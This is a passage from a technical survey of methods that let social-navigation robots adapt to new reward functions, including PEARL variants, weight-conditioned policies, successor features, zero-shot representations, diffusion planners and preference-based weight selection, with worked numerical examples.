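| Gaze, random networks | 542 ± 10 | 460 ± 16 | −90 ± 81 | 203 ± 189 | about 410 |
| Navigation | 344 ± 31 | 297 ± 30 | 133 ± 74 | −7 ± 97 | about 180 |
| Driving | 65 ± 3 | 56 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 | 51 ± 1 | about 30 |

RBF-PEARL beat PEARL by 6% in gaze with weighted sums, 18% in gaze with random networks, and 16% in both navigation and driving. The paper's text and captions sometimes give slightly different figures. In gaze with random networks, for example, the lead is roughly 50 points in the text, 70 in a caption and 82 in the table.

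The RBF layer's lead in navigation is the least certain of the four. The difference is 47 points, but both methods varied by about 30 points from run to run. With only five runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 92 points, so the RBF layer probably helps, but the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to large. This interval assumes that the spreads in the table are standard deviations, as labeled. The paper mentions standard errors elsewhere, and if the spreads are standard errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

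In three of the four rows, MAML and RL² scored lower than SAC did with 200 steps and no meta-training. Their scores in the gaze task with weighted sums were negative. A head that keeps still incurs no movement penalty and earns points whenever somebody walks into view, so these policies were probably still making a lot of useless movements. Ballou and colleagues blame the poor data efficiency of on-policy methods, which seems right. But this means the table compares PEARL with methods that had hardly begun to work, and it doesn't show how well they would have done with longer training. In driving, where they did learn something, PEARL's lead over MAML was only 5 points.

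It is hard to tell from these scores how well a robot behaves. If the driving score is a plain sum of rewards, an agent that spent all 200 steps on a single ring would earn about 67 points, so RBF-PEARL's 65 is respectable. The navigation score has no such reference point. Ballou and colleagues do not report how often the robot reached its target, bumped into someone or entered a comfort zone, and an average over 20 reward functions can hide a few on which the robot behaves terribly. Any faults in the reward function also affect the score. If the printed formulas are accurate, part of the 344 points may come from the robot staying further from people than they need.

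### Comparison with ordinary training

Ballou and colleagues twice compared meta-RL with training a new policy for each reward function. In the first comparison, SAC had only 200 steps of experience per task, the same number that meta-RL used to adapt. To make up for the limited experience, they ran many more training updates per step than usual. SAC still scored 23% lower than RBF-PEARL in gaze with weighted sums, 25% lower in gaze with random networks, 47% lower in navigation and 53% lower in driving.

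These percentages are hard to interpret because returns have no natural zero. If the designer added 1 point to every step, the ranking of policies would stay the same, but all the percentages would shrink. A baseline score for a robot that does nothing, or moves at random, would have helped. The comparison is also uneven, since SAC had only 200 steps of training in total, while RBF-PEARL had more than a million before its 200. It still suggests that training from scratch is a poor choice when only 200 steps are available in a new setting.

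In the second comparison, SAC trained for longer, with the usual number of updates per step. In both versions of the gaze task, it needed about 50,000 steps to match PEARL and RBF-PEARL, 250 times as many as those methods used to adapt. After 200,000 steps it was still not significantly better than either. In driving it showed no advantage after 100,000 steps. Ballou and colleagues did not include navigation, the task closest to a delivery robot's work, in this comparison.

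SAC's failure to end up ahead is suspicious, because a policy trained at length for one reward function should normally outperform one that has to serve a whole family. Ballou and colleagues found that SAC's best settings depended strongly on the task and that none suited every task, so their SAC probably performed worse than it could have. A designer who tuned it for each reward function might reach a good policy in fewer steps, but would need several extra training runs to find the settings.

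A designer would also rarely train a care-home policy from nothing if the office robot already works. The obvious approach is to change the reward function and continue training, but Ballou and colleagues do not compare their method with this. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a simulated car that has to merge among vehicles with different driving styles. Its meta-trained policy adapted faster than an ordinary policy trained for a different situation, and within about ten gradient steps it matched a policy trained for the target situation. This is encouraging for meta-RL in general, but the car was adapting to other drivers rather than to a new norm. A gradient step is also not comparable with an adaptation step, because one update can use a lot of driving data.

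### When meta-training pays for itself

If ordinary training takes 50,000 steps per reward function, and meta-RL takes $M$ steps once and then 200 per reward function, the two cost the same after $n$ reward functions, where

$$50{,}000\,n = M + 200\,n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{M}{49{,}800}$$

Meta-training in the gaze environment took 1.6 million steps for weighted sums and 1.8 million for random networks. It therefore saves steps overall only after roughly 32 and 36 reward functions respectively. That would not be worthwhile for a single robot in a single office, but a hospital that tries ten candidate reward functions on each ward would reach that point on its fourth ward.

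The break-even point depends heavily on how quickly SAC trains. If better settings halved SAC's training to 25,000 steps, the hospital would need between 65 and 73 reward functions to break even. In navigation, where meta-training took about 6 million steps, the break-even point would be 120 reward functions if SAC needed 50,000 steps for each, and 30 if it needed 200,000. A norm outside the task family would require new meta-training, which would restart the break-even count.

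A simulated step, however, uses only a little computing time, while a step on a ward takes up the time and patience of staff. If the alternative is to train a physical robot among patients, meta-RL in simulation is worthwhile even for a single reward function, provided that what the robot learns still works on the ward. If ordinary training can also run in simulation, meta-RL mainly saves waiting time. When a nurse asks for the robot to keep further away, the designer can show the result after 200 steps instead of 50,000, which makes it much easier to try several versions in one session.

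### Four routes across the room

Ballou and colleagues plotted the path of RBF-PEARL's robot through the room under four sets of reward weights to check that the adapted policies behave differently.

With all the weight on the goal, the robot had trouble reaching it. It bumped into people twice and failed to change its path in response. This reward function has no penalty for collisions, but the people were in the robot's way, so it should have learned to go round them even when rewarded only for reaching the goal. The encoder or the policy may have had too little training with such extreme weights. If all combinations of weights are equally likely, only about one training task in 10,000 gives the goal more than 90% of the weight, and the robot trained on 100 tasks.

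With more weight on the velocity component, the robot reached its target. Ballou and colleagues think it had learned to control its speed and turning better. This is a little odd because the component only penalises speed in front of people. But slowing down near them may have kept the robot from getting stuck against them.

With more weight on the social and approach components, the robot actively avoided people, even when that meant missing its target. It may have adapted well to a poorly chosen reward function. With enough weight on keeping away, the robot may get more reward by staying in an empty part of the room than by reaching its target. A designer who saw this plot would know to raise the goal weight, and the method is meant to help designers find such problems quickly.

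The four paths are easy to tell apart, so the reward weights clearly affect the policy. But each path is a single example, and none shows a robot that is both considerate and reliably punctual. Weights between those plotted might produce such a robot.

### Other robots that learn social behaviour with meta-RL

Ballou and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of meta-RL in social robotics, by Li, Castellano and Gao (2020), in which a robot learned to approach groups of people.

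Castellano and Gao had already worked on the same problem with ordinary deep RL, in the 2018 study with exact positions and camera images. There the robot has to join two people who are talking and facing a shared space between them. Gao and colleagues based the reward on a social force model, in which the robot earns reward by moving the way three forces push it. One force pushes it out of people's personal space, another moves it towards a place from which everyone shares the middle space equally, and a third keeps it from standing apart from the group. A reward like this accounts for the conversational group, which Ballou's five components leave out because they treat two people talking as two separate obstacles.

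Other researchers have used meta-RL to handle changes in a robot's surroundings rather than in its norms. *Infusing Model Predictive Control into Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Shin, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2021) combines off-policy meta-RL with a planner that uses a model of the robot's motion to look a short way ahead. During meta-training, the planner sometimes takes over when the robot detects an event that planning can handle well. The policy can learn from the resulting transitions, even though a different controller produced them, because the learning is off-policy. After meta-training, the robot drives without the planner, which saves a great deal of computing time. In simulations with moving obstacles, some of which followed recorded pedestrians, the method learned more efficiently and navigated better than the alternatives. The recorded pedestrians walked realistically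 but could not step aside for the robot or show disapproval.

One study from before 2020 did test a meta-trained robot with people. In *Fast Adaptation with Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Trust Modelling in Human-Robot Interaction*, Gao, Sibirtseva and colleagues (2019) had participants escape from a virtual maze with help from a physical Pepper humanoid robot. Participants saw the maze's walls, keys and exit through headsets. At three points, the robot chose one of four things to say, such as offering a particular key, and the person answered yes or no. The researchers had first used MAML to train the robot on simulated people whose reactions to each option varied at random. The robot then had twelve runs through the maze to learn what its partner wanted.

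Participants found this robot more trustworthy than one that used Exp3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices, and felt that it trusted them more. Twelve runs is far less experience than Ballou's 200 steps, but the problem was also far smaller, with four options at each point and no movement to control. To keep the answers consistent, the researchers told participants which key they needed and what information to ask for, so the robot was adapting to a script. The higher ratings can't be attributed to meta-learning alone, because the robots differed in design as well as prior training, and only one used a neural network.

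## Giving the policy the reward function directly

PEARL's encoder infers the reward function from rewards that the robot has collected. In the navigation experiments, however, the reward function is already known. Ballou and colleagues draw five weights and calculate every reward from them, but the encoder must still infer the function from 200 steps. A designer on a ward would often know the reward function too, since somebody has to write it before a program can calculate the rewards.

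### When the designer already has the weights

As the earlier example with a goal and a social component showed, a designer can recover the weights of known components from a few recorded rewards by solving linear equations. For the gaze robot, whose three weights add up to 1, the rewards from two sufficiently different steps would be enough, and this method has no encoder that could collapse. A designer who still has the weights can skip this calculation and feed them to the policy. Ballou's Oracle, which received the weights this way, outperformed PEARL on the gaze task.

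Ballou and colleagues object that this option is "restricted to parameterized reward functions, which are not always available". They have a point in two situations.

Some reward functions exist as code but share no parameters with one another. Among the random networks in the gaze task, for example, the largest have about 115 weights and biases and the smallest far fewer, so there is no fixed list of numbers to feed to the policy. Swapping two units in a network also changes the list without changing the reward function. Candidate reward functions for a ward might also share no parameters, since one might penalise blocking doorways and another might reward serving whoever has waited longest.

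The other is a reward that comes as a score without an explanation. A nurse might press a button whenever the robot does something annoying, without being able to state the rule. The designer has no formula to read weights from and cannot calculate how the nurse would have judged other steps. This is the strongest argument for inferring a representation from new experience. But somebody would have to score all 200 adaptation steps, and Ballou and colleagues themselves think rewards from users suit simple tasks with few examples, not problems that need hundreds of samples.

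### Policies that take the weights as input

Training a policy on the weights is ordinary RL with a longer input. At the start of each episode, the program draws random weights $w$, calculates rewards from them and shows them to the policy along with the state:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w)}\big[\, J_w\big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s, w)\big) \Big]$$

Here $J_w$ is the expected return under the weights $w$. In a new setting, the designer types in new weights and the robot's behaviour changes on the next step.

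Dance and Choi (2020) describe a system of this kind that they built with colleagues for a robot delivering drinks in a café. Its policy takes seven numbers as input. Four set the robot's maximum linear speed, angular speed, linear acceleration and angular acceleration. The other three are parameters of the reward: the shortest acceptable time to collision with anything that moves, the penalty for going below that time, and the penalty for an emergency stop. The reward also favours short, quick journeys, but the designer cannot adjust those terms.

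With a minimum time to collision, the distance at which the penalty starts depends on the robot's speed. If the minimum is 3 seconds, a robot approaching someone at 1 metre per second incurs the penalty from 3 metres away, and one approaching at half that speed incurs it from 1.5 metres. The system enforces speed limits separately from the reward by multiplying the network's output by the chosen maximum, so the robot can't command a higher speed however much reward it would gain. This is a simple way to enforce a strict rule, which a weighted sum of rewards could only encourage the robot to follow.

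Dance and Choi trained the policy with soft actor-critic, which PEARL also uses, on several simulated robots moving through the same building with different settings. The network has a memory of the robot's surroundings, and the seven numbers enter after that memory. A robot that has just delivered full cups can therefore switch to a faster setting for the dirty ones without losing its memory of where the chairs are, which would be difficult with separate policies.

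A single policy used in every setting might perform worse in each than a policy trained only for that setting. In three kinds of simulated floorplan, Dance and Choi found a negligible difference in total reward between their adaptable policy and policies trained for a single setting. This is encouraging, but only three of the seven numbers affect the reward, and two of those concern the same thing. The result is therefore weaker evidence that one policy can handle five components that conflict.

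de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, found that such a policy can be hard to train. Their robot has to get past one person on the way to its goal. The designer divides a total weight of 1 between keeping away from the person, saving time, and imitating a demonstrated path, which in the experiments was a scripted loop around the person. Progress to the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for collisions always count in full. No choice of weights can therefore turn off the collision penalty, as Ballou's random weights sometimes nearly do. The penalty still has a price, equal to 20 seconds of delay when all the adjustable weight is on saving time.

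This method is an example of *multi-objective RL*, which keeps the rewards for different objectives separate. The critic predicts a return for each objective, and the policy maximises the weighted sum of these predictions. Keeping the rewards separate also makes better use of data, because training can reuse a recorded step for weights that the robot was not following at the time. For example, if a step has a distance penalty of −4 and a time penalty of −10, its reward is −4 when all the adjustable weight is on distance, −10 when it is all on time, and −7 when the two share it equally.

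In 3,300 simulated runs with 33 combinations of weights, de Heuvel's robot always reached its goal without a collision. De Heuvel and colleagues also trained a baseline using standard soft actor-critic, with the weights as an extra input and a single combined reward. It succeeded in only 45% of runs, or 55% after they lowered the discount factor. This doesn't contradict Dance and Choi's results, because their system is different and the scripted loop deliberately conflicts with the other two objectives. But a designer can't assume that the standard method will work.

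De Heuvel and colleagues then ran their policy on two physical robots, a Turtlebot 2 and a Toyota Human Support Robot, although they had trained it only for a simulated Turtlebot. Both robots changed their paths when the weights changed, and neither hit anyone. They got the moving person's position from an external tracker, which a ward would not have. In training, the person had always stood still. When a real person walked towards the robots, the robots followed the chosen weights less closely and sometimes turned in sharply as the person passed.

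They criticise Ballou's method because its robot needs "an adaptation training phase" before it can follow new objectives. The robot does need 200 steps to adapt, but "training" is misleading because PEARL changes no network weights during them.

### Computing rewards on stored data

If a reward function is written as code, the robot can adapt to it without new trials or shared parameters. The designer can run the new code on stored transitions from earlier work or simulation to calculate the reward the robot would have received at each step. This works for any rule that depends only on recorded information. If the robot never recorded whether a nurse was on the phone, no program can calculate a penalty for interrupting calls.

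Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, built an encoder for this purpose. It takes 32 recorded states with their rewards, in no particular order, and outputs a Gaussian estimate of $z$. A second network, the decoder, has to predict the rewards of *other* states from $z$. In simplified form, the two networks minimise

$$\sum_{k} \big(R(s_k) - \hat{R}(s_k, z)\big)^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{32 states and rewards})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

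where $\hat{R}$ is the decoder's prediction. Frans and colleagues train the encoder on three kinds of random reward function: reaching a given state, weighted sums of the state's coordinates, and small random networks. Once it has settled, they freeze it and train a policy that takes $z$ as input, using only recorded data. Freezing removes one of PEARL's difficulties, because the meaning of $z$ no longer shifts while the policy is learning to use it. The KL penalty remains, so dimensions could still collapse.

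On simulated tasks with a four-legged robot in a maze, two running robots and a robot arm in a kitchen, the policy averaged 57 points out of 100. Two other methods, which the next two parts of this section explain, scored 24 and 18, even though they received 5,120 scored states instead of 32. These methods did better when the task was to run at a certain speed, where one of them scored 64 and 51 on the two running robots, compared with the policy's 34 and 20. They also used a different underlying RL algorithm, so the encoder may not account for all of the policy's overall lead.

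Thirty-two states could be too few for social norms, because many norms rarely apply. If 1% of the recorded states involve contact with a person, a random sample of 32 has about a 72% chance of containing none of them. The encoder then receives no information about whether the new reward function penalises contact. PEARL's robot has a similar problem if it bumps into nobody in its 200 steps. With stored data, however, the designer can pick states that include the rare events, or calculate thousands of rewards with very little computation.

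PEARL could also use stored data in place of the 200 new steps that Ballou's robot takes for each test task, provided that the stored transitions resemble those a trained robot would collect.

### Successor features

The rival that scored 18 uses *successor features*, which come from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The idea is to learn what a policy will do separately from how much each thing is worth. Let $\phi$ be a list of features of a step, such as the reward components, and suppose that the reward is $\phi^\top w$. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it will collect:

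$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \phi_{t+k}\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w$$

The weights appear only in the second formula. When they change, calculating a known policy's return takes one multiplication per feature and no further experience.

The delivery robot from the first section has two features, arriving and being close to somebody. With a discount factor of 0.95, the short route collects a discounted total of 0.377 arrivals and 1.798 steps close to somebody, while the detour collects 0.226 arrivals and no steps close to anybody. An arrival is worth 10 points.

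| Route | Arrivals | Close steps | Return, penalty 0.2 | Return, penalty 1 | Return, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.377 | 1.798 | 3.41 | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| Detour | 0.226 | 0 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.26 |

The outer penalties are those of the office and the care home. If the penalty in a third setting is 1, the robot can calculate that the detour is better there without trying either route again.

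In each state, the robot can take the action with the highest return under any of its stored policies, which is called *generalised policy improvement*. The resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best stored policy but may not be optimal, since a robot with policies for only these two routes will not find a third between them. *Universal* successor features address this by training one network on many values of the weights $w$, which it takes as an input. De Heuvel's critic is nearly the same, since it predicts a separate return for each objective from the state and the weights.

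Successor features can only evaluate reward functions that are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. Suppose the only feature is the distance to the nearest person. On one route, the robot is 2 metres from somebody for two steps. On another, it is 1 metre away and then 3. Ignoring discounting, the distances add up to 4 metres on both routes, so the routes get the same value whatever the weight. A designer who wants to penalise coming within 1.5 metres of a person needs the second route to score lower.

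Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, remove this restriction. They are two of the three authors of the variational meta-RL study, and they use a hospital robot that delivers meals as their example. Instead of a total for each feature, their method learns how often each *value* of the features will occur:

$$\xi^{\pi}(s,a,x) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\big(\phi_{t+k} = x \mid s,a\big), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \int R(x)\, \xi^{\pi}(s,a,x)\, dx$$

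Here $x$ is one possible value of the features. For one of the two routes above, the method would record two steps at 2 metres. For the other, it would record one step at 1 metre and one at 3 metres. Any function of distance can then score the routes.

They tested the method on simulated robots that learned many tasks in a row. In one experiment, the robot learned 300 tasks in which it collected objects whose value depended on colour and shape. Ordinary successor features did about as well as the new method when the rewards were nearly linear, but achieved less than half its return when they were strongly non-linear. The other experiment used 40 versions of the three-marker driving task that Ballou and colleagues later borrowed. In that experiment, ordinary successor features did worse than learning each task without transfer, and the new method did best.

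With 11 bins per feature, as in part of these experiments, five features have 161,051 combinations of values, and storing how often each one occurs takes space. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda avoid this by treating each feature separately, which works only if the reward is a sum of one function per feature. Ballou's navigation reward has that form, but a rule against being both fast and close does not, unless the designer makes "fast and close" a feature of its own.

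They also found that the advantage over ordinary successor features largely disappeared when the robot had to learn the features itself. They consider it natural to supply the features and the reward function because roboticists usually design both by hand. This is also a good reason not to infer a reward function that the designer has just written.

### Representations for any reward function

*Zero-shot RL* does not use hand-picked features. The robot trains without knowing any of its future tasks, and must then follow a new reward function with no further training or planning. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced one of the main methods, the *forward-backward representation*, which is the competing method that scored 24 in the test above.

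It starts from a table $M^\pi$ with the discounted time that a policy will spend in each state and action from each starting point. The return is this table multiplied by the list of rewards. The table is huge: a robot with 1,000 positions and five actions has 5,000 combinations of the two, so its table has 25 million entries. Touati and Ollivier approximate each entry by multiplying two short lists of $d$ numbers. The forward list $F$ describes where the robot is heading, and the backward list $B$ describes the place it might reach. The designer turns a reward function into a representation by averaging over stored data:

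$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(s_i,a_i)\,B(s_i,a_i), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a \; F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

When the policy receives the reward function directly, no encoder has to learn what rewards look like and the designer doesn't have to choose a task family. If training were perfect, the policy would be optimal for every reward function.

In practice, $z$ loses information about the reward function. Suppose the new reward function gives −1 next to a patient and +1 next to a laundry trolley, the two situations are equally common in the data, and $B$ has the same values for both. The terms cancel and $z$ is 0, so the robot gets no information about the reward function. As with posterior collapse, the designer would see no effect from a reasonable reward function.

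*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. That means 5,000 dimensions in the example above, and infinitely many for a robot that moves continuously. With fewer dimensions, the predicted return can be wrong by any amount for some reward functions. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach also point out that training is circular, because $F$ and the policy depend on each other, and that it may never converge.

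The proof concerns the worst case, but a designer who wants to weigh distance against speed doesn't need every reward function. Touati and Ollivier suggest training $B$ only on the parts of the state that matter, such as the robot's position. In their experiments, about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this circularity by learning the representation for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improving on that policy once. Their version performed 24% better on average across ten simulated domains. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) caution that this does not guarantee optimal behaviour. For example, the method estimates the value of starting a detour as if the robot would then follow the old policy, which might turn back. Di Ventura and colleagues also ran a small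 test in a four-room grid, where several zero-shot methods made similar total errors for different reasons.

Researchers now call large policies of this kind *behavioural foundation models*, and Zheng and colleagues compare giving one a reward to prompting a language model. In 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues applied the approach to whole-body humanoid control, as did Li and colleagues with BFM-Zero, a "promptable" model. Rewards for posture or movement depend mostly on the robot's own body, but social norms also depend on the people nearby and how they react. The data for a ward robot would therefore have to include many encounters with people, some of them clumsy.

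### When people can only give scores

None of this helps with the nurse and the button, because no program can calculate the nurse's scores for old data. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, study this case. They assume that the scores are roughly a weighted sum of known features and estimate the weights by least squares:

$$\hat{z} = V^{-1}\sum_{k} \phi(s_k)\, r_k, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{k} \phi(s_k)\,\phi(s_k)^\top$$

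The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there is little data. The matrix $V$ records which features the robot has tested. If the robot stands still for 200 steps, $V$ grows in only one direction, and the estimate remains uncertain in all the others. PEARL's product of Gaussians would instead shrink the variance of every component of $z$.

The robot then picks behaviours that it expects to earn a high return or that lead to features it has rarely tested. On a simulated grid of 81 squares with nine features and noisy rewards, it found the right behaviour after about 100 to 150 steps. That is not far below Ballou's 200, in a much simpler world, so even a method designed to learn quickly from scores would need many scores from a busy nurse. The robot might also be unpleasant to work with, because if it had never come within half a metre of a patient, it would try doing so to find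 out how bad that is.

### Steering a planner by style

The planner in *SoGuDiff* takes four numbers between −1 and 1 instead of a reward function. The designer sets them to specify how much space the robot gives people, which side it passes on, how readily it yields, and how carefully it avoids walking through groups. Zero means no preference for the passing side and a neutral style for the other three.

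The planner is a *diffusion model*. It starts with a random path and removes the noise in small steps until a sensible path for the next 1.6 seconds remains. At each step, a network estimates the noise $\epsilon$ once for the scene $c$ alone and once more for each style setting $s_i$. With the settings used in the experiments, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(c) + \sum_i w_i\,\big[\epsilon(c, s_i) - \epsilon(c)\big]$$

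If the estimate for a coordinate is 0.10 from the scene alone and 0.14 with the "more space" style, a guidance weight of 5 multiplies the difference by 5 and gives 0.30. The weights $w_i$ add up to 5, so two active styles get 2.5 each. An optimiser then adjusts the path to respect the robot's speed limits and avoid obstacles, and the robot stops if no acceptable path is found.

The network learns by imitating example paths, each labelled with only one style, and combines the styles later. The designer still has to write a social cost by hand, because a slower planner creates the examples by minimising it. That cost uses distances from research on personal space. The zone around a person has a radius of about 0.5 metres at the lowest setting, 1.2 metres at the neutral setting and 3.7 metres at the highest. Staff may find these distances easier to discuss than reward weights.

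In 500 simulated scenes, raising the personal-space setting from −1 to 1 increased the robot's average distance to the nearest person from 2.27 to 3.28 metres, and no style caused a collision. The styles interact, however. The group style at its highest setting reduced the share of time the robot spent between people walking together from 18% in the neutral style to 7.5%, but also setting the personal-space style to its lowest value brought the share back up to 17%. Raising the personal-space setting alone reduced it to zero. Designers may therefore be unable to combine these styles to make a robot that is bold with individuals and careful with groups.

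The simulated pedestrians ignored the robot, so avoiding collisions was entirely up to the robot. The planner also ran on a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, with a camera-based system to detect people and a laptop attached by cable. The robot's paths differed visibly with the style, but the paper gives no measurements from these runs.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods as their developers tested them. "Nothing" means that the robot can follow the new instruction without first taking trial steps in the new setting.

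| Method | What the designer supplies | Data from the new setting | Rewards covered | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL and RBF-PEARL (Ballou and colleagues) | Code or a score for each step | 200 steps; possibly none if code can score stored data | Those similar to the training family | None |
| Adaptable policy (Dance and Choi) | Seven numbers | Nothing | Three reward settings, plus four motion limits | Café delivery robot |
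| Multi-objective policy (de Heuvel and colleagues) | Three weights | Nothing | Weighted sums of three objectives, plus a fixed core | Turtlebot 2, Toyota Human Support Robot |
| Functional reward encoding (Frans and colleagues) | Code, or scores for 32 states | Nothing if code can score stored data | State-based rewards similar to the random training ones | None |
| Successor feature representations (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda) | A function of known features | Nothing | Sums of one function per feature, if features are continuous | None |
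| Forward-backward representation (Touati and Ollivier) | Code, or scores from new exploration | Nothing if code can score stored data | All in theory; fewer in practice | None |
| Style-steered planner (*SoGuDiff*) | Four style settings | Nothing | No reward function; four styles | Clearpath Jackal |

All three methods that ran on physical robots take a few numbers that a person can set by hand. The other methods may also work outside simulation, since most of their developers were studying general RL and had no reason to build a robot. But for the care home and the office, where the same reward components matter to different degrees, a policy that takes the weights as input seems the obvious thing to try first. It needs no adaptation steps and has no encoder that could discard information about the reward function. Ballou and colleagues' comparison with the Oracle supports this choice for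 gaze, and the same test would be easy to run for navigation.

The choice is less clear if staff are likely to ask for something new. Suppose a ward wants the robot to stop blocking doorways. A policy with a fixed list of weights has no input for this, and the style-steered planner has no such style, so both would need retraining. With functional reward encoding or a forward-backward representation, the designer could write the penalty in a few lines and apply it to stored data the same day, if the robot had recorded where the doors were. Whether the robot would then keep doorways clear depends on how well its representation captures a rule nobody had in mind during training.

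## Choosing a reward function for a new setting

If a ward asks for a robot that keeps doorways clear, the designer may have several versions ready within a day, but someone still has to choose the right one. Ballou and colleagues give this choice as a reason for fast adaptation, but did not include it in their experiments. They scored each policy only by its return, so a robot that closely followed a bad reward function could score well, and nobody judged whether its behaviour was appropriate.

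### The steps of a selection

On a ward, the missing step might look like this:

1. The designer proposes candidates, for example ten sets of weights for the same reward components, based on the ward's manuals and interviews with staff.
2. The robot adapts to each candidate, or simply receives its weights as input.
3. People watch what the robot does under two of the candidates.
4. They say which behaviour suits the ward better.
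5. A program updates its estimate of what they want and picks the next two candidates, which may be new ones.
6. The designer stops when further answers no longer change the choice.

The third step is difficult because different reward functions may produce the same behaviour, as the penalties of 0.2 and 0.8 did in the example of the short route and the detour. Many candidates will also produce similar behaviour in an empty corridor. The designer needs scenes in which the candidates lead to different behaviour, and could find them by simulating the robot with each candidate and keeping the scenes where its paths differ most.

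According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), designers usually alternate between watching the behaviour and rewriting the reward, which guarantees good behaviour only in the environment where they watched it. People can only judge the scenes they see, so if staff judge the robot on a quiet afternoon, their choice may be wrong for the morning round.

Staff can also prefer one behaviour to another when both are bad. If the robot blocks doorways under every set of weights, staff will keep choosing the less bad behaviour, and the program will still select a set of weights. It would help to ask staff occasionally whether the behaviour they prefer is acceptable. If it isn't, more comparisons won't help, and the designer has to add a reward component.

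### Asking which of two behaviours people prefer

Few people know how large a social weight should be, but most can choose which of two robots they would rather meet in a corridor. Dance and Choi used such comparisons, known as *preference queries*, to choose the seven numbers that control their café robot. They consider comparing two options easier than giving a score or ranking several journeys, though each comparison gives less information.

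Their method assumes that every list of seven numbers $w$ has a utility $f(w)$, which measures how well it suits the café. The *Bradley-Terry model* then gives the probability that somebody prefers the robot with list $w_1$ to the robot with list $w_2$:

$$P(w_1 \succ w_2) = \frac{e^{f(w_1)}}{e^{f(w_1)} + e^{f(w_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{f(w_2) - f(w_1)}}$$

In this model, how often people prefer one robot to another depends only on the difference in utility between the two. If a cautious robot has a utility of 1.5 and a brisk one 0.5, people should prefer the cautious robot about 73% of the time. With a difference of 3, they should prefer it 95% of the time, and with no difference, half the time. The model allows for people who change their minds or misjudge a close comparison.

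Training estimates the utilities from people's answers. Each answer corrects the estimates in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the other answer, so an unexpected answer changes them more than an expected one. In the example, that probability is 0.73 if somebody prefers the brisk robot and 0.27 if they prefer the cautious one.

To ask fewer questions, the program needs a measure of how uncertain its estimates are. Dance and Choi estimate $f$ with a *Bayesian neural network*, in which each connection's strength has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Running the network several times, with strengths drawn at random each time, gives several estimates of the same utility. Their average is the best guess, and their spread measures its uncertainty. Suppose the estimates for three versions of the robot are as follows.

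| Version | Average utility | Spread | Average plus spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Brisk | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Hasty | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

For each question, the program takes one version from those with the highest optimistic estimates (the last column) and another from those with the highest averages. Here it would ask people to compare the brisk robot with the cautious one. The brisk robot might be better, and the answer would remove much of the uncertainty. The hasty robot is almost certainly worse than the cautious one, so asking about it would waste people's time. The program draws all its candidates from ranges that a navigation expert considers sensible.

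Five people answered 20 questions each over ten rounds. Dance and Choi then filmed the café robot ten times with the chosen numbers and ten times with numbers drawn at random from the expert's ranges. The same five people each compared six pairs of videos, one from each set. They preferred the chosen numbers in 28 of the 30 comparisons.

This is good evidence that the questions led to a robot these five people liked. The same people answered the questions and judged the result, so other customers might have liked the robot less. The alternatives were also easy to beat because they used random numbers, which are a poor substitute for an expert's tuning. A café owner would want to know whether 100 questions do better than an afternoon of that tuning. Dance and Choi mention simulation experiments in which users preferred the method's results to systems tuned on an expert's guesses, but they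 give no figures. Each video of the chosen version also appeared in three pairs, so the 30 comparisons were not independent.

A hundred answers would be practical to collect on a ward. If each journey lasted 12 seconds, watching 100 pairs would take 40 minutes, or eight minutes each if five people split the pairs equally.

Because human answers are expensive and subjective, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, instead use a program to compare two stretches of a robot's journey through a crowd. The program prefers a stretch without a collision. If the two are equal on collisions, it prefers the one with more progress to the goal. Time spent dangerously close to people only adjusts the confidence of the label, by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program would therefore still prefer a stretch in which the robot got one centimetre further, even if the robot was much too close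 to people throughout that stretch and kept well clear of them in the other. The label would be about 0.62 instead of 0.70. Such labels are cheap and consistent, but they only repeat the designers' own ranking of safety, progress and comfort, and contain no information about what a particular ward wants.

### From spoken requests to weights

Staff may find it more natural to tell the robot what to change than to compare videos. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues built a pipeline that turns such requests into weights for a policy based on de Heuvel's (*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, 2026).

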